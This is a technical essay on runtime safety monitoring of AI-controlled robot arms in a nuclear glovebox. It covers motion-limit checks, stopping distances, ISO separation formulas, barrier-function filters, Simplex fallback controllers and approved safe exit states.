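In one of the bread-heating runs, the bread was already inside the microwave, but the network gave that statement a score of 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578. The tree therefore chose to open the microwave instead of closing it. When Wen and colleagues corrected this one score by hand, the tree chose correctly, so the error came from the score and not from the tree's logic. *Reconfigurable Behavior Trees* (2020) lists poor robustness to noisy perception as a general weakness of decision trees.

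This kind of error could be dangerous in a glovebox. Suppose some samples are solid metal pellets, which the arm may cut, and others are similar-looking capsules of radioactive powder, which it must not cut. A solver can prove that

cut ⇒ labelled as metal,

where ⇒ means "only if". The operator needs a different guarantee:

cut ⇒ actually metal.

Even a decision tree without errors can choose the wrong sub-movement if the classifier mislabels the object. If the classifier labels one capsule in 100 as metal and the box receives 500 capsules a year, the tree will send about five of them to the saw. Mulvana and colleagues kept object classification in their reduced study because a misclassified object can affect other tasks.

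Designers can reduce this risk by basing critical tests on direct measurements. For example, each tool could press a different pattern of switches on the arm's wrist. Three switches give eight patterns, enough for seven tools and "no tool". If pellets weigh 80 grams and capsules weigh 30, the tree could also require a reading of at least 60 grams before allowing a cut. Neither measurement needs a trained model, and engineers can check both sensors with known tools and weights.

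However, the switches only show which tool is attached. The correct tool depends on the sample, so if the sample is misidentified, the wrong tool can still pass the test. Weighing works only when the dangerous objects differ reliably in weight, and the designers wanted AI partly because the samples vary. The arm must also lift a sample to weigh it, which is too late to prevent a bad first grasp. No simple switch can confirm that a path is clear, so that test may need cameras. If the learned controller uses the same cameras, one fault can cause errors in both the test and the controller.

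Sensors will sometimes give doubtful readings, so the designer has to decide what a check should return when that happens. *From Dialogue to Execution* recommends returning "failure" when uncertain, because a false "failure" leads to at most a few retries, while a false "success" lets the robot continue without a condition it needs. This works for identifying the sample, because a "no" makes the arm hold still. But in the repaired glovebox tree, a "no" from the grip sensor allows the tool change, so a broken sensor could bring back the original fault. The designer should instead require positive confirmation that the gripper is empty.

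### How much learned control remains

Mulvana and colleagues say that many of the glovebox's autonomous decisions could be replaced by predefined closed-loop behaviour, which follows fixed rules but responds to measurements, as a thermostat does. They don't say how many. They warn that AI can make an otherwise robust system less safe, and they want a strong justification for each use of autonomy.

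Conventional software seems able to replace learned models in much of the glovebox task. The tool rack stays in one place, so a conventional program can change tools. The walls and frame don't move either, so ordinary path-planning software can handle most of the arm's travel. A hand-written decision tree can set the order of the sub-movements. The arm would then need learned models mainly to identify samples, grasp irregular ones and adapt a cut to the material.

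This would leave a learned controller far fewer places to go wrong, but the remaining ones are difficult. The tree relies on answers from identification, and grasping and cutting involve contact that engineers struggle to model. The second premise is therefore easy to satisfy in a glovebox, but doing so removes less risk than the number of replaced decisions would suggest.

Predefined logic also handles only the situations that somebody foresaw. In any other situation, the arm has to hold still and call the operator, and if this happened every few minutes, the robot would save little labour. Glovebox operators can limit such surprises because they control what enters the box. This is harder for a general-purpose arm that accepts any written instruction, because its designers cannot write a tree in advance for every task a user might request.

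## Checking one motion vector against physical limits

The third premise is that the monitor checks every motion, and checks it correctly, before the arm makes it. By this point the decision tree has chosen a sub-movement, and that choice fixes the limits in force. The learned controller then proposes a motion vector, such as 8 millimetres to the left, and the monitor has a few thousandths of a second to do the following:

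1. Read the measured angle and speed of every joint.
2. Work out where the commanded step would put each link of the arm and anything in the gripper.
3. Compare the result with the limits on joint position, speed, torque and force, and with the forbidden volumes, which are regions that no part of the arm may enter.
4. Add the distance that the arm would need to stop after the step.
5. Accept the step if it passes every comparison, and refuse it otherwise.

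Suppose an arm stretched 0.76 metres from its shoulder is travelling towards a wall, and the next step turns the shoulder joint by 0.6 degrees in a fiftieth of a second. With invented limits, the comparison might look like this:

| Quantity | With the proposed step | Limit while travelling |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder angle | 80.0° + 0.6° = 80.6° | 90° |
| Shoulder speed | 30° a second | 45° a second |
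| Shoulder torque | 35 newton metres | 60 newton metres |
| Contact force | 0 newtons | 10 newtons |
| Links or load inside a forbidden volume | None | None |
| Room needed to stop | 0.08 m | 0.10 m |

The step passes the check in every row, so the arm executes it. None of these checks requires machine learning. The hardest calculation in the first five rows is trigonometry, which ordinary robot controllers do routinely.

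Researchers have built this kind of check around a VLA. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), the learned controller outputs a small change in the gripper's position and orientation. A filter then looks for the joint displacement Δ*q* that comes closest to this change while satisfying

*q*min ≤ *q* + Δ*q* ≤ *q*max,

where *q* stands for the measured joint angles. The filter covers only the arm's movement, however, and the command to open or close the gripper takes a separate route. Opening the gripper halfway through a lift would drop the sample, so a monitor that checks "every motion" also needs a rule for the fingers. The sub-movement can supply one, for example that the gripper stays closed throughout the lift.

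Force is harder to check in advance than position, because it depends on what the arm is pressing against. Many controllers make an arm behave like a spring, which lets a monitor estimate the maximum force. If the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre, a command to move the blade 5 millimetres into a rigid sample produces at most about 10 newtons once the arm has settled, and a 10-millimetre command produces at most about 20. A monitor with a 15-newton limit for cutting would accept the first command and refuse the second. But a fast impact can briefly exceed this estimate, so the monitor also has to limit the blade's speed at contact.

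### Why the tool tip is not enough

Checking only the tip of the tool can miss a collision, because the elbow can hit the wall while the tool is in a good position. This check is tempting because the task is about the tool and the tip's position takes just three numbers.

Most arms for this kind of work have seven joints, one more than they need to set the position and orientation of the tool. The extra joint lets the elbow swing while the tool stays still, much as a person can raise an elbow while keeping a hand flat on a table. If the upper arm and forearm are each 0.5 metres long and the wrist is 0.8 metres from the shoulder, the elbow is 0.3 metres from the straight line between shoulder and wrist. Swinging the elbow 20 degrees around that line moves it 2 × 0.3 × sin 10°, or about 10 centimetres. A check on the tool tip would pass this motion even if the elbow had broken the glovebox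 window, because the tip has not moved.

Checking the elbow costs little extra. For a flat arm with two links of lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂ and joint angles θ₁ and θ₂, the elbow is at

(*L*₁ cos θ₁, *L*₁ sin θ₁),

and the tool is a further (*L*₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂), *L*₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)) away. Any program that works out the tool's position has therefore already worked out the elbow's.

Links are solid, so the monitor must check their whole surface, not just the joints. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) does this with a finite set of sample points. Suppose every spot on the arm's surface lies within 2 centimetres of a sample point, and the monitor enlarges every obstacle by 2 centimetres. If an unsampled spot touched a real obstacle, its nearest sample point would be inside the enlarged obstacle, so the monitor would already have refused the motion. This method loses 2 centimetres of usable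 space around every obstacle, which is a lot in a crowded glovebox.

The held object needs sample points too. Wilkinson and colleagues tested this on a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the objects or along the route, in 1,600 episodes per method. The unfiltered VLA avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes. A filter for the whole arm raised this to 76.7%, and adding the held object raised it to 91.2%. An older filter that protected only the gripper reached 73.0%, but it also modelled obstacles differently, so the small gap between it and the whole-arm filter is weak evidence about whether checking the elbow helps. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's obstacles mostly threaten the gripper and its load, so the case for checking the elbow rests more on geometry than on their results.

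Some of the remaining collisions came from obstacles the cameras never saw and from objects that slipped in the gripper. Their guarantee for the load assumes the load stays within a fixed region around the gripper, so it wouldn't cover the dusty sample that slides through the fingers. On the real arm, they also used a neural network to outline the held object and to mark which objects the arm was allowed to touch. Their filter is therefore not entirely a non-AI monitor, although the part that compares motions with limits uses no AI.

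### Room to stop

A step can end in a safe place and still be too fast. If the arm is a centimetre from a wall and moving towards it too fast to stop, refusing later steps will not prevent a collision. The monitor therefore has to check whether the arm could still stop in time after the step.

During the reaction time *t*, which covers measuring, calculating and starting to brake, an arm at speed *v* travels *v*·*t*. It then brakes at a deceleration *a*. This takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). With a margin for errors, the condition is

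*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*) + margin ≤ clearance.

In the example above, the clearance is 0.10 metres, measured to the edge of a forbidden volume that already includes the 50-millimetre gap the arm must keep from the wall. Suppose *t* is 0.05 seconds, including one control cycle, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, and the margin is 0.02 metres. At 0.5 metres a second, the arm needs 0.025 + 0.0625 + 0.02 = 0.1075 metres, so the monitor refuses the motion. At 0.4 metres a second, it needs 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.08 metres, so the monitor accepts it. The highest acceptable speed is about 0.47 metres a second.

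The speed in this formula has to be the highest the arm could reach before it starts to brake. If the accepted step speeds the arm up, a monitor that uses the speed from before the step will underestimate the distance.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that, in every control cycle, attaches a complete braking motion to the next intended step and checks the two together. If the combination passes, the arm makes the step. If it fails, the arm carries out the braking motion that passed in the previous cycle. By induction, an arm that starts at rest always has a checked way to stop, however bad the controller's next proposal is, so the monitor needs to check only one intended step at a time. The proof assumes that a stopped arm is safe, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

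The proof also depends on the arm braking as predicted, and an unknown load can make that prediction wrong. If a heavy sample halves the available deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, stopping from 0.4 metres per second takes 0.12 metres instead of 0.08, and the monitor would have accepted a motion that ends inside the forbidden volume. A load also changes the torques. An extra 2 kilograms held 0.7 metres from the shoulder adds about 14 newton metres, and a monitor that doesn't include the weight could classify this torque as contact, or classify torque from a real contact as weight.

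The simplest remedy is to assume the heaviest sample that the box will accept. In this example, that lowers the highest acceptable speed from about 0.47 to 0.35 metres a second, whatever the arm is carrying. Alternatively, the arm could weigh each sample at the start of the lift, while still moving slowly, and use the measured weight afterwards.

### When people are nearby

Unlike a wall, a person may be walking towards the arm. This matters less in a sealed glovebox than on an open workbench, though a technician may still reach into the glovebox for maintenance. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a space with people. It sets out two methods that suit a motion monitor.

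In speed and separation monitoring, the arm must stop before a person can reach it. The specification defines a protective separation distance, which is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot:

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r.

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) defines each term. The following example uses the same arm, moving at 0.4 metres a second, and invented sensor values. The arm takes 0.05 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to brake.

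| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*h | The person's movement while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.05 + 0.2) | 0.40 |
| *S*r | The arm's movement while it reacts | 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.02 |
| *S*s | The arm's movement while it brakes | 0.4² / (2 × 2) | 0.04 |
| *C* | How far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.12 |
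| *Z*d | Uncertainty about the person's position | Assumed | 0.05 |
| *Z*r | Uncertainty about the arm's position | About 0.0001 | 0.00 |
| *S*p | Total | | 0.63 |

The arm needs 8 centimetres of clearance from a wall but 63 from a person. Most of the difference comes from the person's movement, because the specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second unless a sensor measures the real one. Slow reactions greatly increase the clearance needed. Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate 2.92 metres for an arm moving at 2.5 metres a second. Their figures imply that reacting and braking take one second in total, during which the person covers 1.6 metres.

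A monitor can also use the formula to calculate the highest speed allowed at a given distance, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does. With the values in the table, the arm can move at up to about 0.17 metres a second when a person is 0.40 metres away, and it has to stand still when the person is 0.25 metres away. This calculation applies to the elbow too. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* notes that engineers generally calculate the distance separately for each pairing of a moving robot part (including the tool and load) with a part of the person's body.

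The other method, power and force limiting, lets the arm touch a person as long as the contact stays below thresholds for pain and injury. The monitor has to limit the arm's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², before contact becomes possible. According to Thumm and colleagues, stopping the arm after it detects a contact comes too late to reduce the first peak in force by much.

The acceptable contact energy depends heavily on whether the person can move away. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which critical skin injuries occurred only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move than when it was trapped. Their program therefore checks whether the arm could trap a hand against a table or between two of its own links. It can rule this out if the gap is wider than the hand or if the arm is moving away from the surface. Otherwise, it applies the stricter limit for trapped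 contacts.

The 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial robots, also allows any contact below 0.25 metres a second. Thumm and colleagues object that a heavy robot can exceed the force thresholds even at this speed, and that the rule permits only blunt shapes. The first objection follows from the formula for kinetic energy. At 0.25 metres a second, 10 kilograms of moving mass carry about 0.3 joules and 100 kilograms carry about 3. The second means that the rule does not cover a glovebox arm holding a saw.

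Both methods are now part of the main standard, because ISO (2025) moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations. The annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims compliance must follow it, but the annexes on contact limits and their validation are informative. The Robot Report describes a similar transfer into Part 1, which covers the robots themselves. However, ISO 10218-2 excludes hazards related to nuclear environments and to handling radiating materials, so a glovebox operator can use its formulas but can't base the safety case on compliance with it.

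### Relative steps and absolute positions

Since ONR and the Environment Agency don't define the vector-by-vector check or the global one that it would replace, what follows is an interpretation.

A global check might rely on cameras that track markers on the arm, but cameras in a glovebox get dusty, and the arm can block their view. A vector check might compare the proposed displacement with the limits before the arm moves, or compare the actual displacement with the commanded one afterward. Either version of the vector check may be attractive because it needs little more than joint sensors and arithmetic.

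A check that looks only at displacements can miss small errors that add up over many steps. Suppose the monitor accepts any step that lands within 1 millimetre of where it should, and a slightly bent gripper or a badly calibrated joint makes every step 0.5 millimetres too long in the same direction. Each step passes, but after 200 steps the arm is 100 millimetres from where its commands should have put it. At 50 steps a second this takes four seconds, and the error equals the 50-millimetre gap to the wall after two.

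The errors are a problem because they all point the same way. If each were equally likely to point forwards or backwards, 200 errors would typically add up to about 0.5 × √200, or 7 millimetres. Calibration errors don't cancel like this, so the designer has to assume the worse case.

Errors can build up even when every sensor is perfect. AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a method that keeps a robot safe by allowing only motions along a surface of permitted states, as if it were moving over a sphere. A real controller moves in short straight steps, and a straight step along the surface of a sphere ends slightly above it. On a sphere with a radius of 1 metre, a 10-millimetre step ends 0.05 millimetres too high. After 200 such steps, the robot is about 10 millimetres off the surface. Taking twice as many steps of half the length reduces this to about 5 millimetres. Shorter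 steps would never remove the error completely, so the method includes a correction that keeps pulling the robot back to the surface.

An absolute reference would fix both problems, and it doesn't have to be a camera. In *Safe-Night VLA*, the commanded step is relative, but the filter adds it to the latest measured joint angles and compares the total with fixed limits. An error in one step shows up in the next measurement instead of going unnoticed in a running sum. This removes the drift in the invented case if the joint sensors can detect it. They can't detect a bent gripper, and a one-degree error in a shoulder sensor misplaces a tool 0.76 metres away by about 13 millimetres. The arm could touch a metal peg in a known place before each task, which would reveal both faults without a camera.

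On this reading, the sandbox participants were right to want a check on every vector, but that check can't replace knowing where the arm is. If they meant that the monitor needs no absolute position, the third premise would fail within seconds in the example above.

### Between measurements

A monitor checks the arm at intervals, and the arm keeps moving in between. An arm moving at 0.5 metres a second and checked 50 times a second travels 10 millimetres between checks. It could therefore hit a rod 6 millimetres thick that stands between two clear positions.

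One way to cover the positions between checks is to enlarge the obstacles. If no part of the arm travels more than 10 millimetres between checks, every point on its path lies within 5 millimetres of a checked position, so 5 millimetres of padding is enough. Thumm and colleagues instead calculate all the space each link could occupy during a whole interval and enclose it in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Their calculation allows for a maximum deviation from the commanded path and a maximum delay and error in the measurements. If the real delay exceeds the assumed maximum, the guarantee no longer applies.

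The gap between the arm and an obstacle can shrink more during a delay if the obstacle is moving too. Wilkinson and colleagues measured how long it took to turn a map of the workspace into constraints on the arm. A map with 1-centimetre resolution throughout took about 262 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 42 centimetres. That delay would have made it more dangerous near people than a coarser map, despite its precision. A 3-centimetre map took only 6.5 milliseconds but blurred the gaps between objects. The team settled on a coarse map of the whole workspace with a fine one around the task, which took 8.5 milliseconds.

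The value of *t* in the stopping formula also has to be the worst delay, not the average, which can be hard to establish when the monitor depends on uncertified software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses this problem for a walking robot, whose stopping time depends on its balance and its point in the stride. The paper uses the longest stopping time measured and does not claim a certified distance. An arm bolted to a frame doesn't need to keep its balance, so its worst stopping time is easier to find, but engineers still have to measure it with the heaviest load and in the least favourable posture.

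### Whole chunks or single steps

When a VLA outputs an action chunk, the monitor can check all the motions at the start or each one just before the arm makes it.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) takes the first approach. Each time the VLA produces a new chunk, the filter adjusts the whole chunk at once, on the grounds that its motions belong together. In a demonstration, an arm putting a bowl on a plate detoured around a fragile bottle. Looking ahead is useful in a glovebox. If motion 40 of 50 would push the blade too far, the monitor can reject the chunk before the cut begins, whereas a monitor that checks one step at a time would stop the arm with the sample partly cut.

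But a person who was 1.6 metres away when the monitor approved a one-second chunk could be touching the arm when the chunk ends. Errors in the predicted positions also add up. With an error of 0.5 millimetres a step, the fiftieth position is off by 25 millimetres. Wilkinson and colleagues argue for checking single actions because checking whole chunks is slow to respond to obstacles that enter the workspace. They also point out that correcting each action independently can carry the arm steadily further from the VLA's plan.

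They address this by treating the chunk as a path to follow rather than a set of commands. On the real arm, the VLA produced a new chunk 10 times a second, and the filter adjusted the motion along the path 150 times a second. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) also turns each chunk into a smooth path. It then checks short pieces of that path, each with a stopping motion attached, until the next chunk arrives. The arm brakes along its intended path, which keeps it in positions that are likely to have appeared in the learned controller's training.

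For the glovebox, it makes sense to check both the whole chunk and each motion in it. The check of the whole chunk can reject a plan that is bound to hit a wall or a joint limit, but it can't approve the later motions, because the states they will start from haven't been measured yet. Those motions have to be approved one at a time, using the latest joint angles.

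## Stopping, correcting or handing over after a refused motion

When the monitor refuses a motion vector, the arm still needs a command for the next fiftieth of a second. The monitor can correct the proposed motion, stop the arm, or hand control to another program. Whichever it does, the fourth premise requires the arm, its load and their surroundings to end up in a safe state in which they can remain. Any of these responses will usually be adequate for an empty arm travelling through the box. The choice matters more when the arm is holding or cutting a sample, or touching a person.

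### Correcting the motion

A correction interrupts the task least. A monitor that replaces an unsafe motion with the nearest one its rules allow is a safety filter, and engineers often build one around a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the arm's state that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

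where α is a positive constant. While *h* is large, it may fall quickly. Near zero it may only fall slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so an arm that starts in a safe state stays in one.

In one dimension, let *h* be the distance to a wall in metres and *v* the arm's speed towards it. Then d*h*/d*t* is −*v*, and if α is 2 per second the rule becomes

*v* ≤ 2*h*.

At 0.1 metres from the wall, the arm may move at up to 0.2 metres a second, so the filter reduces a requested speed of 0.5 metres a second to 0.2. If the controller keeps requesting 0.5, the filter keeps lowering the speed as the arm gets closer. After one second, the arm is about 13 millimetres from the wall and moving at less than 3 centimetres a second.

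In more than one dimension, the filter looks for the allowed motion **u** that minimises

‖**u** − **u**proposed‖².

Suppose the controller requests 0.5 metres a second towards the wall and 0.3 along it. The nearest allowed motion is 0.2 towards the wall and 0.3 along it, so the arm keeps the harmless part of its planned motion. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such monitors, lists these smooth, minimal changes among the reasons for the method's growing popularity.

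The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the arm, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real machine differs enough from the model. For example, a heavy load might make the arm sag towards the wall at 0.02 metres a second on top of its commanded speed. Under the rule above, an arm that starts 0.1 metres away and moves as fast as the rule allows would touch the wall after about 1.2 seconds. The designer can allow for the sag by changing the rule to *v* ≤ 2*h* − 0.02, but this requires knowing how fast the arm can sag.

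The actuators must also be able to slow the arm as quickly as the rule requires. An arm following *v* = 2*h* has to decelerate at 1 metre per second squared when it is moving at 0.5 metres a second. To let the arm work faster, a designer might choose *v* ≤ 10*h*, which permits 0.5 metres a second until the wall is 5 centimetres away. If the arm can decelerate at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs more than 6 centimetres to stop from that speed, so it hits the wall.

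Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has broken no rule yet but can't avoid a crash. The function *h* must therefore be negative in every state from which the machine can't recover, so it usually has to depend on speed as well as distance.

The filter relies on the measured distance to the wall. If the sensor overstates that distance by 30 millimetres, the arm can run into the wall. The designer has to subtract the largest possible error from every reading, which somewhat reduces the arm's working space.

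Sometimes no allowed motion exists. Suppose the glovebox's second arm is 0.1 metres from the first and approaching it at 0.3 metres a second. At that distance, the gap may shrink at no more than 0.2 metres a second, so the first arm has to retreat at 0.1 metres a second or more. But if a wall is 0.02 metres behind it, the same rule limits its retreat to 0.04 metres a second. The filter can't satisfy both limits, so the system needs another response, such as stopping both arms.

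### Stopping along a checked path

Stopping works only if the arm has room to stop, so Thumm and colleagues check a braking motion along with every step. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022), an earlier study, applied the same idea to a learned controller.

Thumm and Althoff simulated a six-joint arm on a workbench next to a person. The learned controller chose a new target for the joints every 0.2 seconds, while a conventional checking program ran every 4 milliseconds and took half a millisecond on average. The program could therefore respond to the person's movements about 50 times between the controller's decisions.

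The arm has gentle acceleration limits for ordinary motion and limits five times higher for emergency braking. With the higher limits, a joint turning at its top speed can stop in a little over 0.2 seconds instead of more than a second. The program assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres a second, so a hand could come about 45 centimetres closer while the arm brakes. It calculates all the space the person could reach during that time and accepts the motion only if the arm's path, including the braking, stays clear of that space.

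The simulated person followed recordings of a real one who walked to a table and used a wrench. Thumm and Althoff ran two experiments, with these approximate results:

| Experiment | Collisions with the moving arm, no checks | Collisions with the moving arm, with checks | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 20% of episodes | None | Both versions reached the target in 65% of episodes |
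| Person in the way of the shortest path | 25% of episodes late in training | None | Only the version with checks learned to go around the person |

With random targets, the arm with checks failed in about 35% of episodes. In about 10% of episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. In the other 25%, the arm ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking its way. The collision prevention is impressive, but it was shown in simulation and depends on reliable measurements of the person's position.

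Frequent stops slow down the work. Thumm and colleagues later recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how far an arm would get along its path in the same workspace. An arm that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base covered only 6.8% of the distance it would have covered without any safeguard. An arm that stopped at the last possible moment before contact covered 59.2%, and one that could touch people at low energy covered 92.6%. In a trial on a real arm, the last two methods covered 55.9% and 93.7%.

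Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm against a certified measuring device that imitates a trapped body part. They tested four tool shapes and five parts of the body, and no reading exceeded its limit. However, their method limits only the first impact, not the force that lasts afterwards, so an arm that has stopped correctly can still hurt someone it has trapped. They added a separate reaction for the lasting force, which used a force sensor and responded within a tenth of a second.

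### When a stopped arm is still dangerous

Conventional robots often just shut down when they reach a limit. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, Alexander Robey says this was often sufficient because engineers could anticipate most risks, but robots with AI need a more layered approach. In the glovebox, shutting down can be the wrong response even to an anticipated risk.

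If stopping an arm means cutting its power, a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop the sample it is holding. A 2-kilogram sample that falls half a metre lands with about 10 joules of energy, roughly 20 times the limit that Thumm and colleagues use for a blunt impact on a hand. A gripper avoids this if a spring holds it closed or if it keeps its power while the arm's joints lock. Neither design helps with the dusty sample that slides through the fingers at 2 millimetres a second. With 8 millimetres of contact left, a motionless arm will drop it in four seconds, so it is safe only once it is resting on something.

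If the arm stops with a hot sample next to one of the box's rubber gloves, the heat could make a hole in the containment even though the arm is still and hasn't dropped the sample. The definition of a safe state has to include the surroundings, so the arm may need to move the sample to a heatproof tray before it stops.

When the arm is using a saw, each way of stopping has risks. If the arm stops but the blade keeps turning, the blade can overheat the sample and throw out more dust. If the blade stops in the cut, it may jam there. The best response is probably to back the blade out along the cut and then switch it off, but a blade that has already jammed would drag the sample with it, so the system would first have to check the motor's current for signs of a jam.

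If the arm pins a person, it has to move off them. In 1981 a robot at a Japanese plant crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had climbed over its safety fence. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), opening the fence would have cut the power, but his colleagues didn't know this and could not help him. Plant Engineering's *Identify and mitigate robotic hazards* describes a die-casting operator who died in 1984 after getting stuck between a robot and a steel safety pole.

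Even a quick shutdown may not free someone pinned by the arm, because many arms have brakes that lock when the power goes off. Leaving the power on can also be harmful. Suppose an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, and its target position is 50 millimetres beyond the point where it met the person. It will keep pressing with 100 newtons until the target changes.

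The arm could back away the way it came, but another person may have stepped into that space. Alternatively, the motors could support only the weight of the arm and its load, so that the person can push the arm aside. But if the controller's figure for the load is 2 kilograms too low, the arm will sink onto the person with a force of about 20 newtons.

A robot that must balance can't simply switch off either. If a rigid robot has its centre of mass one metre above its ankles and leans by one degree, it will lean by ten degrees about a second later unless something corrects it. Its safe state might be kneeling, and it has to start kneeling before it leans too far.

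### Handing over to a fallback controller

Lowering a sample or kneeling takes a series of deliberate movements, so the monitor has to give control to a program that can carry them out. The Simplex architecture is a design for this that engineers have used in aircraft and robots. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, describe its three parts:

- The advanced controller does the work well, but nobody has proved it safe. In the glovebox this is the learned controller.
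- The fallback controller is simpler and usually slower, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine within a safe region.
- The decision module checks the state of the machine at regular intervals and decides which controller is in charge.

The decision module must switch while the fallback controller can still succeed. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the advanced controller in this case. If the system had taken over at 300 feet, it would have had about a third of a second for the same manoeuvre.

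A similar deadline applies to the slipping sample. Suppose the fallback controller needs two seconds to lower the sample to the bench, and the decision module checks the grip every half second. At 2 millimetres per second, the sample slides up to 1 millimetre before the next check and 4 millimetres during the lowering, so the decision module has to switch as soon as less than 5 millimetres of contact remain. If it waits until 3 millimetres remain, the sample will fall after a second and a half, even if the fallback controller works correctly.

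Desai and colleagues changed the design in two ways with SOTER, a programming framework for robots. The first was a proved rule for returning control to the advanced controller. The fallback controller must bring the machine into a smaller, safer region before the decision module switches back. Otherwise, control could keep switching between the two controllers while the machine is close to danger. In the glovebox, the learned controller might regain control only after the arm has put the sample down and grasped it again with at least 8 millimetres of contact.

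Second, SOTER divides protection into modules. Earlier designs often placed one Simplex system around a whole robot, which could make the fallback controller too difficult to design or verify. For a surveillance drone, Desai and colleagues built separate modules for planning the route, following it and landing before the battery ran out. Each module has its own fallback, and the modules' proofs combine into one for the whole drone. A glovebox could likewise have one module for slipping samples and another for distances to the walls.

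They tested the system in simulation and on real drones, including with faults deliberately added to the advanced controller, and report that it kept the drone safe. But the obstacles were stationary and known in advance, the work did not account for wind, and the proof relies on accurate estimates of the drone's position. A sample in a gripper is harder to track, because the fingers hide part of it from the cameras.

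Proving in advance that the fallback controller is safe is often the hardest part. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, explain that engineers have a direct method of proving this for machines with linear equations and limits, but not for nonlinear ones, which include jointed arms. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.) They replace the advance proof with checks at run time, so even the fallback controller can be a neural network.

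In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller adds a series of commands that should bring the machine to safety afterwards. The decision module checks the complete series. If it passes, the machine carries out the first command and the module stores the rest. If it fails, the machine carries out the next command from the series already in store. For an arm moving near a wall, four cycles might go like this:

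| Cycle | Proposed series | Result of the check | What the arm does | Left in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward, brake, hold | Passes | Moves forward | Brake, hold |
| 2 | Forward, brake, hold | Fails, too close to the wall | Brakes | Hold |
| 3 | Back, brake, hold | Not finished in time | Holds | Hold |
| 4 | Back, brake, hold | Passes | Moves back | Brake, hold |

The arm is safe in every cycle because each command comes from a series that has passed the check, even when both controllers produce bad commands. A slow calculation is also harmless, as cycle 3 shows. Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Without the checks, the networks caused a collision. With them, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart, and their paths came to resemble a roundabout.

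The run-time check needs an accurate model of the machine, and the last command in the series has to be safe to repeat forever. An aircraft can't hold still, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that don't intersect. The final "hold" in the table is safe for an empty arm but not for one with a slipping sample. If the model leaves out the slip, the decision module will approve a series in which the sample falls to the floor of the box.

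### Approved exits and time for the operator

The right response depends on what the arm is doing, so designers have to choose one for each sub-movement. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, calls for approved exit states, which specify how a robot should end an action when it loses permission to continue. Stopping midway can create its own risks. Losing permission also differs from a fault, because the robot may be working properly and doing something physically safe. Existing industrial standards for machine states and batch processes may already define some exits, but Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check that they cover every case.

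Approved exits for the glovebox might look like this:

| When the monitor refuses a motion | Approved exit | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling with an empty gripper | Brake and hold | A worn joint brake |
| Closing the fingers on a sample | Open the gripper and hold | A sample that rolls away |
| Carrying a sample | Lower it to a clear surface and release it | No clear surface within reach |
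| Cutting | Back the blade out, switch it off and hold | A jammed blade |
| Touching a person | Stop pushing and let the person move the arm | A wrong figure for the load |

Three of these exits still require the arm to move, so the monitor needs rules for those movements too. If it keeps applying the cutting limits while the blade backs out, it might block the exit.

Participants in the 2023 sandbox discussed the same problem more generally, and listed whether a safe state exists among the key evidence for a safety case. According to ONR and the Environment Agency, the participants advised that if the AI fails, the system should automatically enter a safe state, indicate the fault clearly and give the operator enough time to make an informed decision. The operator might then reassess the situation, recover the task or call for maintenance.

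Under this advice, the safe state must last at least as long as the operator may need to respond. If the operator may need ten minutes to read the alarm, look at the camera images and decide, the arm must be able to stay as it is for at least ten minutes. It can do so if the sample is on the bench, but not if the sample will slip out of the gripper in four seconds, even if the arm itself stays still.

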